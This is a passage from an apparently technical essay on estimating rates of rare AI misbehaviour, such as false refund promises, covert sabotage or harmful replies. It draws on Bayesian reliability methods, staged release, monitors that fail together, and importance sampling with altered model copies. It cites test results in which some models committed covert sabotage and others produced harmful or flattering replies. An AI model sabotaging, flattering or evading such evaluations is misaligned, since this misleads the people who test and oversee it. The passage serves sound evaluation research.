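Even a tester who started out only 1% sure that the model never exhibits the behavior would be 91% sure after 1,000 trials with no cases. This confidence is surprisingly high because the alternative is a rate drawn from a uniform distribution. A model with such a rate has only a 0.1% chance of passing 1,000 trials, so almost any other explanation accounts for a clean run better.

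Suppose the tester thinks instead that the model, if not perfect, has a rate somewhere between zero and 0.1%. Such a model has a 63% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, so a clean result raises the belief in perfection from 50% to only 61%. If the alternative is a rate of one in a trillion, the belief barely changes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the same in its worst case, where no number of clean trials reduces the probability the assessor gives to rates just above zero.

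Any strong belief in perfection therefore has to come mostly from something other than the trials. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and considers it only for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory in which the belief comes from the standards that the developers followed. Singpurwalla and Lai think such a prior can be appropriate when engineers have already tested the software and removed most of its flaws.

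It is hard to justify a belief that a language model never makes a false promise, because the model normally picks each word at random from a distribution that gives every word in its vocabulary some probability. Unless the developers cut off the improbable words, every reply has some chance of appearing. Even with a cut-off, someone would have to show that it removes every wording of a false promise in every conversation. A belief in perfection is easier to defend for a simple part outside the model, such as a filter that blocks every message containing the word "refund", because engineers can check it by reading the code. But the filter supports a narrower claim, since a model can promise someone their money back without using that word.

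A single case also takes the belief from 99.9% to zero. With a smooth prior, the posterior changes much less. *First time seeing a rare event* explains that, under the Jeffreys prior, one case in *N* trials gives a 95% interval from about 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N*. For 1,000 trials, that is about 0.01% to 0.47%.

Testers usually lose little by asking whether the rate is practically zero, meaning below a stated tolerance, instead of exactly zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines the usual test for a tolerance of 1%, which requires 299 clean trials. A process with a rate of 0.5% passes this test about 22% of the time. When it does, testers would be right to conclude that the rate is within the tolerance but wrong to conclude that it is exactly zero.

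### Stating only part of a belief

Most people could not defend a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to defend one point on it, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%". Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation, originally to assess safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. Among all the priors that fit the stated belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

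Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most a larger value *u*. When there are no cases, the least favorable prior puts all its probability at two points:

- The probability θ has to lie between zero and ε. It goes at ε, because a clean run is least probable there and so does least to confirm the belief.
- The remaining 1 − θ has to lie above ε. It goes just above *u*, where the claim is false but a clean run is as probable as it can be for a false claim.

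Bayes' rule then gives the posterior confidence *C* after *n* clean trials:

*C* = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *u*)^*n*]

Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed:

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − *u*)]

When both rates are small, the denominator is very close to *u* − ε.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They took the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as *u*, and set ε a hundred times lower as the manufacturer's goal. The difference *u* − ε is 1.079 × 10^−8. For 95% posterior confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the calculation goes as follows:

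- With strong prior confidence (θ = 0.9), the numerator is ln(0.095/0.045), or 0.747, and the cars need 69 million miles without a fatality.
- With weak prior confidence (θ = 0.1), the numerator is ln(0.855/0.005), or 5.14, and they need 476 million.

The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles. An assessor with 50% prior confidence would need almost the same number, 273 million.

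The figure of 69 million miles is low because the assessor was 90% sure from the start that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 95% sure would need no miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people want from self-driving cars.

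The same formula applies to the customer-service model. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the model makes false promises in at most 0.1% of conversations, and has some prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The classical bound needs 2,995 clean trials, so a company that wants to rely on only 830 should justify its 90% prior probability. This method cannot support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%, however many clean trials the company runs, because the least favorable prior puts no probability on rates that low.

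After a single case, the method requires much more evidence. The least favorable prior then moves θ from ε to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a failure is least likely. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10^−15 per mile to allow for unavoidable failures, such as a tire failing on a highway. Without the floor, no number of miles would be enough to support the claim. With it, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

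Salako and Muhammad measured how much a Bayesian result depends on the exact shape of the prior. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of rates: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favorable prior that matches those three probabilities, the same conclusion requires 46,861 clean runs.

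### What could justify a prior for a new model

In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright list four kinds of evidence about safety-critical software: experience with similar earlier systems, evidence that the development process works, testing, and expert judgment. Language models have many similar predecessors, but there is little evidence yet that any training process reliably prevents a given behavior. Most of the prior knowledge will therefore probably have to come from experience with earlier models.

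Suppose the previous customer-service model made no false promises in 10,000 trials and the new one makes none in 1,000. With a uniform prior, counting the old trials in full gives an upper bound of 0.027% on the new model's rate. Counting each old trial as a tenth of a trial gives 0.15%, and ignoring them gives 0.30%. Kerman advises against taking earlier data at face value, because conditions differ between studies. The new test cannot show which weight is right, since a model with a rate of 0.03% would pass it 74% of the time and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 37% of the time.

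The best guide to how much weight to give the old trials is how much the rate has changed between past versions. If a company has measured a behavior in several successive models and the rate has never changed by more than a factor of two, it can reasonably rely on the old trials, but not if one update raised the rate twentyfold. Old models are the poorest guide to the updates that most need testing, such as those with a new training method or new tools.

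Related behaviors can also help when the behavior itself has never occurred. The company could measure how often its model invents delivery dates, misquotes prices or overstates a warranty, and use the spread of those rates as a prior for false refund promises. It should choose which behaviors to include before seeing their rates, or it may be tempted to keep only the rare ones. It should also consider whether refunds differ from the rest. For example, if the developers trained the model specifically not to promise refunds, a prior based on the other behaviors may be too high.

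A hierarchical model does this more systematically. It treats the rate for each behavior, or for each AI model, as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the data together. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a framework for analyzing AI evaluations this way. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they jointly analyzed the five laboratory tasks in their trial.

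In the covert-sabotage tests by Lynch and colleagues, ten of 12 models had no cases in 20 runs each. The beta distribution that best fits the 12 counts is roughly Beta(0.06, 1.2). Using this distribution as the prior for one of the ten models with no cases gives a posterior of Beta(0.06, 21.2) and an upper bound of about 1.6%, compared with 13.9% from that model's 20 runs alone.

The lower figure deserves little trust because the calculation takes the fitted distribution as exactly known, although the fit depends heavily on the two models that had cases. The calculation also assumes that nobody had reason beforehand to expect some models to behave differently from others. A full hierarchical model would include the uncertainty about the common distribution, but it would also need a prior for that distribution, and with only 12 models this prior would considerably influence the result.

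Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they combine a few trials of a rare side effect. *Random-effects meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* warns that standard methods can seriously distort the results in such cases, and proposes a hierarchical model with a weakly informative prior, which gently discourages extreme values. The prior stabilizes the calculation but cannot replace missing data on how much the rates vary. For covert sabotage, we would learn more about that variation by testing another 30 models than by running more tests on the same 12.

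## From zero cases in testing to rates at deployment scale

A customer-service model can answer 1,000 test messages without making a false promise even if it makes one in 0.3% of its replies. If the company then uses it for a million similar messages, that rate would produce 3,000 false promises. The true number may be far lower, perhaps even zero, but the test doesn't rule out 3,000.

### Expected cases and the chance of at least one

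If the rate is *p* and the model handles *M* further messages, the expected number of cases is *Mp*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. The two figures are nearly equal when *Mp* is well below 1. When *Mp* reaches 3, the chance of at least one case is 95%. A model with a rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of producing at least one case in a million messages.

The formula for the expected number of cases holds even if the cases are not independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one case requires independence. If one confusing price change causes hundreds of false promises on the same day, long stretches without any become more likely, and the days that do have false promises have more of them.

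General-purpose models handle far more than a million messages. OpenAI said in July 2025 that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and the number has almost certainly grown since. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs less than once a day on average would take about 7.5 billion trials without a single occurrence, which is equal to three days of messages from all users.

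### Predicting whether the next uses will be clean

The figure of 3,000 comes from an upper bound on the rate. A forecast should instead average over all possible rates, weighted by their probability after the test. Under a uniform prior, the posterior density after *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*M*, the chance that *M* further uses are clean, and integrating over *p* from 0 to 1 gives the probability of no cases in those uses. This is the formula that Singpurwalla and Lai discussed, with the total *N* written as *n* + *M*:

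(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *M* + 1)

The table applies this to a model with 1,000 clean trials and compares the result with the Jeffreys prior.

| Further messages | Expected cases if the rate is 0.3% | Chance of no cases, uniform prior | Chance of no cases, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 50% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 9% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

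Under the uniform prior, a test with no cases gives only even odds that an equally long run afterwards will also have none. A 95% probability of no cases in the next *M* uses requires about 19*M* trials without a case, or 19 million trials for a million messages.

Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of seeing no cases in *M* further messages is roughly the square root of *n*/(*n* + *M*). For a million messages, this is about 30 times the chance under the uniform prior, although the expected number of cases is only halved, from about 1,000 to about 500. The chance of seeing no cases in a million messages depends mostly on how much probability the prior gives to rates near or below one in a million, and 1,000 trials can hardly distinguish such rates from ones a hundred times higher.

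### When the number matters and when one case is too many

Some harms add up gradually. If honoring a false promise costs the company $40 on average, honoring 3,000 such promises would cost $120,000, which the company can weigh against what the model saves. The company will also learn the true rate soon after release from the cases that occur.

Other harms are unacceptable even once. Suppose a model manages a company's servers and could delete customer records beyond recovery. To keep the chance of any such deletion below 1% over a million uses, the rate must be below about one in 100 million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 million clean trials, or 300 for every planned use. Under the uniform prior, a 99% probability of no deletions takes 99 clean trials per planned use, which is also impractical.

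*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. A manufacturer that pays compensation after each accident may care mainly about how many accidents there are, while a public authority that authorizes the cars only if it is confident they will cause no harm cares whether there will be any.

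### The limit that safety engineers met first

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

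In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test such software. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years.

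These times are long partly because a flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second. If a system received only one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. AI developers can test quickly by running many copies of a model at once, but users run many copies too, so the ratio of uses to tests may not improve. Butler and Finelli add that someone must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

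Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. From data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise argue against basing safety claims directly on a falling trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars.

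Littlewood and Strigini also derived the predictive formula for continuous operation. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to another *t* hours without one. A 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first. Only very strong prior knowledge can reduce this requirement. Engineers who want to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe the claim before they start.

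### Hundreds of millions of driverless miles

The figure of 275 million fatality-free miles for self-driving cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, if it equaled the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles before release to demonstrate safety in terms of fatalities.

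Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven about as many miles as the RAND figure. It counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives a total of 271 million by September 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of 50 million miles a quarter, so the total has presumably passed 275 million.

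This does not refute the RAND study, because Waymo drove most of those miles in commercial service rather than in tests before release. The mileage alone also does not show that the cars' fatality rate is below the human one, because the calculation assumes that nobody died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person was killed. The human rate in the RAND study includes all road deaths, regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison would count this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, and the human rate covers many kinds of roads and vehicles that Waymo's driving does not.

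The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 200, a gap far too large to be chance. By contrast, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fairly precise fatality rate would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take 44 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

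### Weaker claims and evidence about design

When testing cannot support the required failure rate, engineers can sometimes relax the requirement. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. After re-examining the safety of the whole plant, engineers found that one in 1,000 was enough.

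A company can do the same with an AI model by giving it less responsibility. If staff approve every refund before the model promises it, the company can tolerate a much higher rate of mistaken proposals.

Another option is to rely on evidence about how developers built the system. Aviation certifiers do this for software by requiring good development practices instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient for a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, the next project's probability of success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming a uniform prior. After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next project falls short. AI developers are probably in a weaker position, because they change their training methods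 often and few models stay in use long enough to count as proven successes.

Even a small chance that a safety argument is wrong can make the overall risk much higher than the argument's estimate. Strigini (2025) considers an argument that a system has a one-in-10-million risk of an accident per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong.

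Strigini suggests adding a weaker backup claim based on other facts. If the engineers could show that the risk is at most one in 10,000 even when the main argument fails, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. For an AI model, the main argument might be that training removed a behavior, and the backup might be that the model has no access to the tools it would need to do much damage.

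### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can also add a second system to catch the model's failures. Suppose the customer-service model makes false promises in 0.1% of conversations, and a monitor misses 1% of the false promises that testers plant in randomly chosen conversations. If the two fail independently, one false promise gets past the monitor in every 100,000 conversations.

Failures may well not be independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood reports that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would predict. Designers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any program.

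For example, suppose all the model's false promises occur in the most confusing 1% of conversations, and the monitor misses half of the false promises there but would miss only 0.5% elsewhere. Its average miss rate across conversations is still about 1%, but it misses half of the false promises the model actually makes, so 500 get through in a million conversations instead of ten.

Littlewood describes an arrangement that needs a more plausible assumption. Sizewell B's main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Engineers may have good reason to believe the backup is perfect. To be cautious, they can assume that if it is not, it fails whenever the main system does. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million.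 This requires only that the backup's imperfection be independent of the main system's failures.

Suppose a model can issue refunds, but a fixed rule in the payment system blocks any refund without a matching order. The company is 99% sure that the rule works perfectly. If the model attempts unmatched refunds in 0.3% of a million conversations, the expected number that get through is at most 30. But that average comes from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of up to 3,000. If even one is unacceptable, the relevant risk is the chance that any get through, which is at most 1%. It would be very hard to establish a limit that low by testing the model alone.

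### Releasing in stages

The remaining reply is to release the system on a small scale and expand only as its record grows. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how large each stage can be:

- The assessor states a prior probability *P* that the system will never cause an accident through a design fault.
- The assessor chooses the required probability that the next stage will have no accidents, such as 95%.
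- The method calculates the largest next stage that meets this requirement under the least favorable prior consistent with *P*.
- If that stage is clean, its uses join the record and the assessor repeats the calculation.

Let *k* be the size of the next stage divided by the number of clean uses so far, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. The same faulty system would get through both the past uses and the next stage with probability *x*^(*k* + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next stage is clean is

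[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k* + 1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

The assessor does not know *x*, so the method uses the value of *x* that makes this probability lowest. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, that probability is 94%. The table gives the prior probability needed to reach 95%, and the number of stages it would then take to go from 1,000 clean uses to a million.

| Next stage as a multiple of the clean record | Prior probability needed | Stages to reach a million |
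|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 38 |
| 1 | 82% | 10 |
| 5 | 92% | 4 |
| 100 | 95% | 2 |

An assessor who starts 82% sure can double the total at each stage. The 5% risk applies to each stage separately, but over ten stages the worst-case chance of an accident is about 18%, the same as the initial doubt. Staged release therefore does little to prevent a first accident if the system is faulty. Its main benefit is that the accident will probably happen while the system is in limited use, so the developer can stop before many more occur.

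Growth also shortens the time that a clean record covers. With *k* = 5, one clean year justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, total use rises with the square of time, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that the same record covers only about another 17 months. Use of an AI product may grow even faster. If its total use doubles every month, the record never covers more than about another 2.6 months, however long the product has been running.

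The method is harder to apply to language models because few people could justify believing that the rate is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues also consider a belief that the rate is below some small value, but then, as with other conservative Bayesian methods, no clean record, however long, can support a rate below it. Developers would need other evidence to lower that value as the release expands.

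The record must also come from the same system in the same conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies self-driving cars that move to a new environment. In its numerical example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old environment provide only as much evidence as about 120 in the new one, even though the new one has fewer adverse scenarios. A new version of a model may likewise have to repeat some of the stages.

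Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, add that this kind of calculation requires perfect detection of failures, so false promises that customers don't report weaken the record, just as failures that a grader misses weaken a test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a safety claim can also be too optimistic when the records of failures don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, even if the assessor tries to use those records cautiously.

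The basic method is too strict for a behavior that the company can tolerate in small numbers, because a single accident removes all confidence. For false promises, the company could instead set a limit for each stage in advance. If it allows at most four in the first 10,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.092%, so it should expect at most about 92 in the next 100,000.

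## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

If a model answers 1,000 test messages without making a false promise, the tester can put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of false promises. But the chance of a false promise may have been one in 200 for some messages and one in a billion for others, and a single clean reply to each doesn't show which is which. Testers can learn more by measuring the chance for each message than by counting false promises.

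### From a yes or no to a probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behavior. The underlying rate for a population of inputs is the average of their elicitation probabilities.

The direct way to estimate an elicitation probability is to run the model many times on the same input and count how often the behavior occurs, but if the probability is small, the count will usually be zero.

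A tester who can see the model's probabilities can sometimes avoid sampling. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the six tokens of a short false promise have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the promise's probability is 0.00004, or one in 25,000. The tester gets this figure in a single calculation. But it covers only one wording, and the probability that the model makes the false promise at all is the sum of the probabilities of its many possible wordings.

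Elicitation probabilities also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a given input produces the behavior either every time or never, apart from small hardware irregularities. Testers should therefore use the same settings as the released product.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior an evaluation can miss if it grades only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They graded one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1.

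| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who relied on greedy answers would have found Llama-3.1-8B harmless on more than 98% of the requests, although most of those requests had a small chance of getting a harmful reply.

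Some of the replies counted as harmful may be false alarms, because another model graded them. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the tested model never failed. The grader's error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests, but the rate may differ between models. False alarms matter much more here than in a test that recorded no cases, so people should read the flagged replies, at least for requests with only one or two of them.

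### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every input takes a lot of compute, and estimating probabilities near one in a million would take far more replies. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing replies from a different model that often shows the behavior, usually an altered copy of the original. The tester then weights each reply to correct for the difference between the two models.

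Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the reply *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the copy gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible replies of

*f*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing by *g*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*g*(*x*) × [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

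The sum of this over all replies is the average of [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over replies drawn from the copy. The tester therefore draws *k* replies from the copy, adds up the weights *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) of those that show the behavior, and divides by *k*. The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every bad reply that the original can.

Suppose the original model answers a certain message with a false promise in one of two wordings, A with probability 0.08% and B with probability 0.02%, so the elicitation probability is 0.1%. The altered copy uses A in 40% of its replies and B in 10%, which gives both wordings a weight of 0.002 (0.0008/0.4 and 0.0002/0.1). In 100 replies from the copy, the tester might find 37 with A and 12 with B. The estimate is then 49 × 0.002/100, or 0.098%, very close to the true 0.1%. If the tester sampled 100 replies from the original instead,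 there would be about a 90% chance of finding no false promises.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by adjusting the models' internal activity while the models ran. With 1,000 replies per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to ordinary questions. The method's advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

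A stronger alteration makes the behavior more common but also makes the copy less like the original, so the weights vary more. Small differences multiply over a long reply. If the original gives each token of a 200-token reply 5% more probability than the copy does, the reply's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. One way Angell and colleagues limit this is to have the copy write only the beginning of each reply and the original write the rest, so that only the beginning affects the weight. They give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but they tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Today's AI agents, which can write many thousands of tokens in one task, would be a much harder case.

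### How the estimate can be falsely low

The copy may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original uses wording A with probability 0.01% and wording B with probability 0.09%, so the elicitation probability is still 0.1%. The copy uses A half the time but B only once in 100,000 replies. The weights are 0.0002 for A and 90 for B.

In 999 of 1,000 batches, a hundred replies from the copy contain no B. With 50 replies that use A, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining batch, a single B raises the estimate to about 90%. The average over all batches is correct, but a tester who runs only one batch will almost certainly report a figure ten times too low.

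Testers often check the effective sample size, which drops when a few large weights dominate the estimate. This check misses the problem in a batch without B, because all 50 weights are equal and the estimate looks perfectly stable. If the copy could not produce B at all, even an unlimited number of samples would give 0.01%. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing some of the original's probabilities into the copy's at each token, which keeps every reply possible, though some may still be too unlikely to appear in a few hundred samples.

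Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this problem is common because training a copy to show a behavior more often tends to concentrate its probability on the few forms that are easiest to find. Their method adjusts the training to limit this concentration and, unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, needs no initial examples of the behavior. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion.

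For one family of events (the presence of particular tokens) with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. But with 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, one estimate in 20 was typically off by a factor of 16 or more. Yang and colleagues also tried the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which uses a score to guide small changes to replies it has already found. That approach found no cases of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

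The estimates that matter most for a claim of absence are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from their accuracy comparison if 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply. No practical number of direct runs could confirm one of their estimates, 5 × 10^−12 for Phi-4, and the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude if the copy missed one way of failing. Ordinary samples from the original model are therefore still useful. About 3,000 samples without a harmful reply limit an input's elicitation probability to 0.1%, however the model might fail.

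### Earlier work on inputs and reaching rare events in steps

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simpler problem of estimating how often a random input would make one particular token the model's most probable next token. Their models had only one to four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, with methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity on ordinary inputs.

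Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest tokens the search often found no triggering input and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. The main method based on internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which error is worse depends on the use, but someone who wants to claim that a harmful behavior is absent should probably prefer an overestimate, which may cause unnecessary work, to a zero that wrongly supports the claim.

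Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into more likely steps. If an event requires six steps, and each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the event's probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate each step's chance from a modest number of samples. Parulekar and Liu's version works on the model's internal activity and requires a statistical model of normal activity, so errors in the statistical model carry over into the estimate.

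Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of a rare behavior by copying and thinning unfinished replies in stages. Suppose a tester starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 1%, and pauses them partway. If one seems to be heading toward a false promise, the tester replaces it with 50 copies that each have a weight of 0.02%, and randomly thins the other 99 to 50 whose weights still add up to 99%. The original model then finishes all 100. If five of the 50 copies end in a false promise and none of the other replies does, the estimated rate of false promises is 5 × 0.02%, or 0.1%.

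Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average whatever signs the tester uses to sort the unfinished replies. Poor signs make the method less efficient, though, and an inefficient run can easily find no cases and return an estimate of zero. Because all the text comes from the original model, the tester can regrade the same replies under a new definition of the behavior.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They find that once the behavior is no longer common, the logarithm of its rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. If the rate is 10% when the blend is 60% original and 1% when it is 70% original, extending the line gives a rate of 0.001% for the original model.

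On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method took up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separated requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 runs from requests that produced none. It checked how well the method ranks requests, not whether the predicted rates are right, so the score would be the same if every prediction were ten times too low.

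### Precise estimates for too few inputs

Small changes to an input can greatly change its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often shifted the estimates by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of the request with an estimate of 5 × 10^−12 had an estimate of 0.15%. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed that such differences are real. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply within 100 samples to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

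A tester needs many inputs as well as precise estimates. Even if each of 1,000 randomly drawn messages has a tiny elicitation probability, up to 0.3% of all messages could still be much riskier, so the upper bound on the overall rate stays at about 0.3%. Lowering this bound requires an assumption about the messages the tester has not seen.

Angell and colleagues tested whether their estimates predict the highest elicitation probability among a set of new inputs. If a share *F* of test inputs have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to the test and used the rest to stand in for deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the deployment inputs closely resembled the tested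 ones. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest test result, so predicting any higher value requires extrapolation.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test inputs. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

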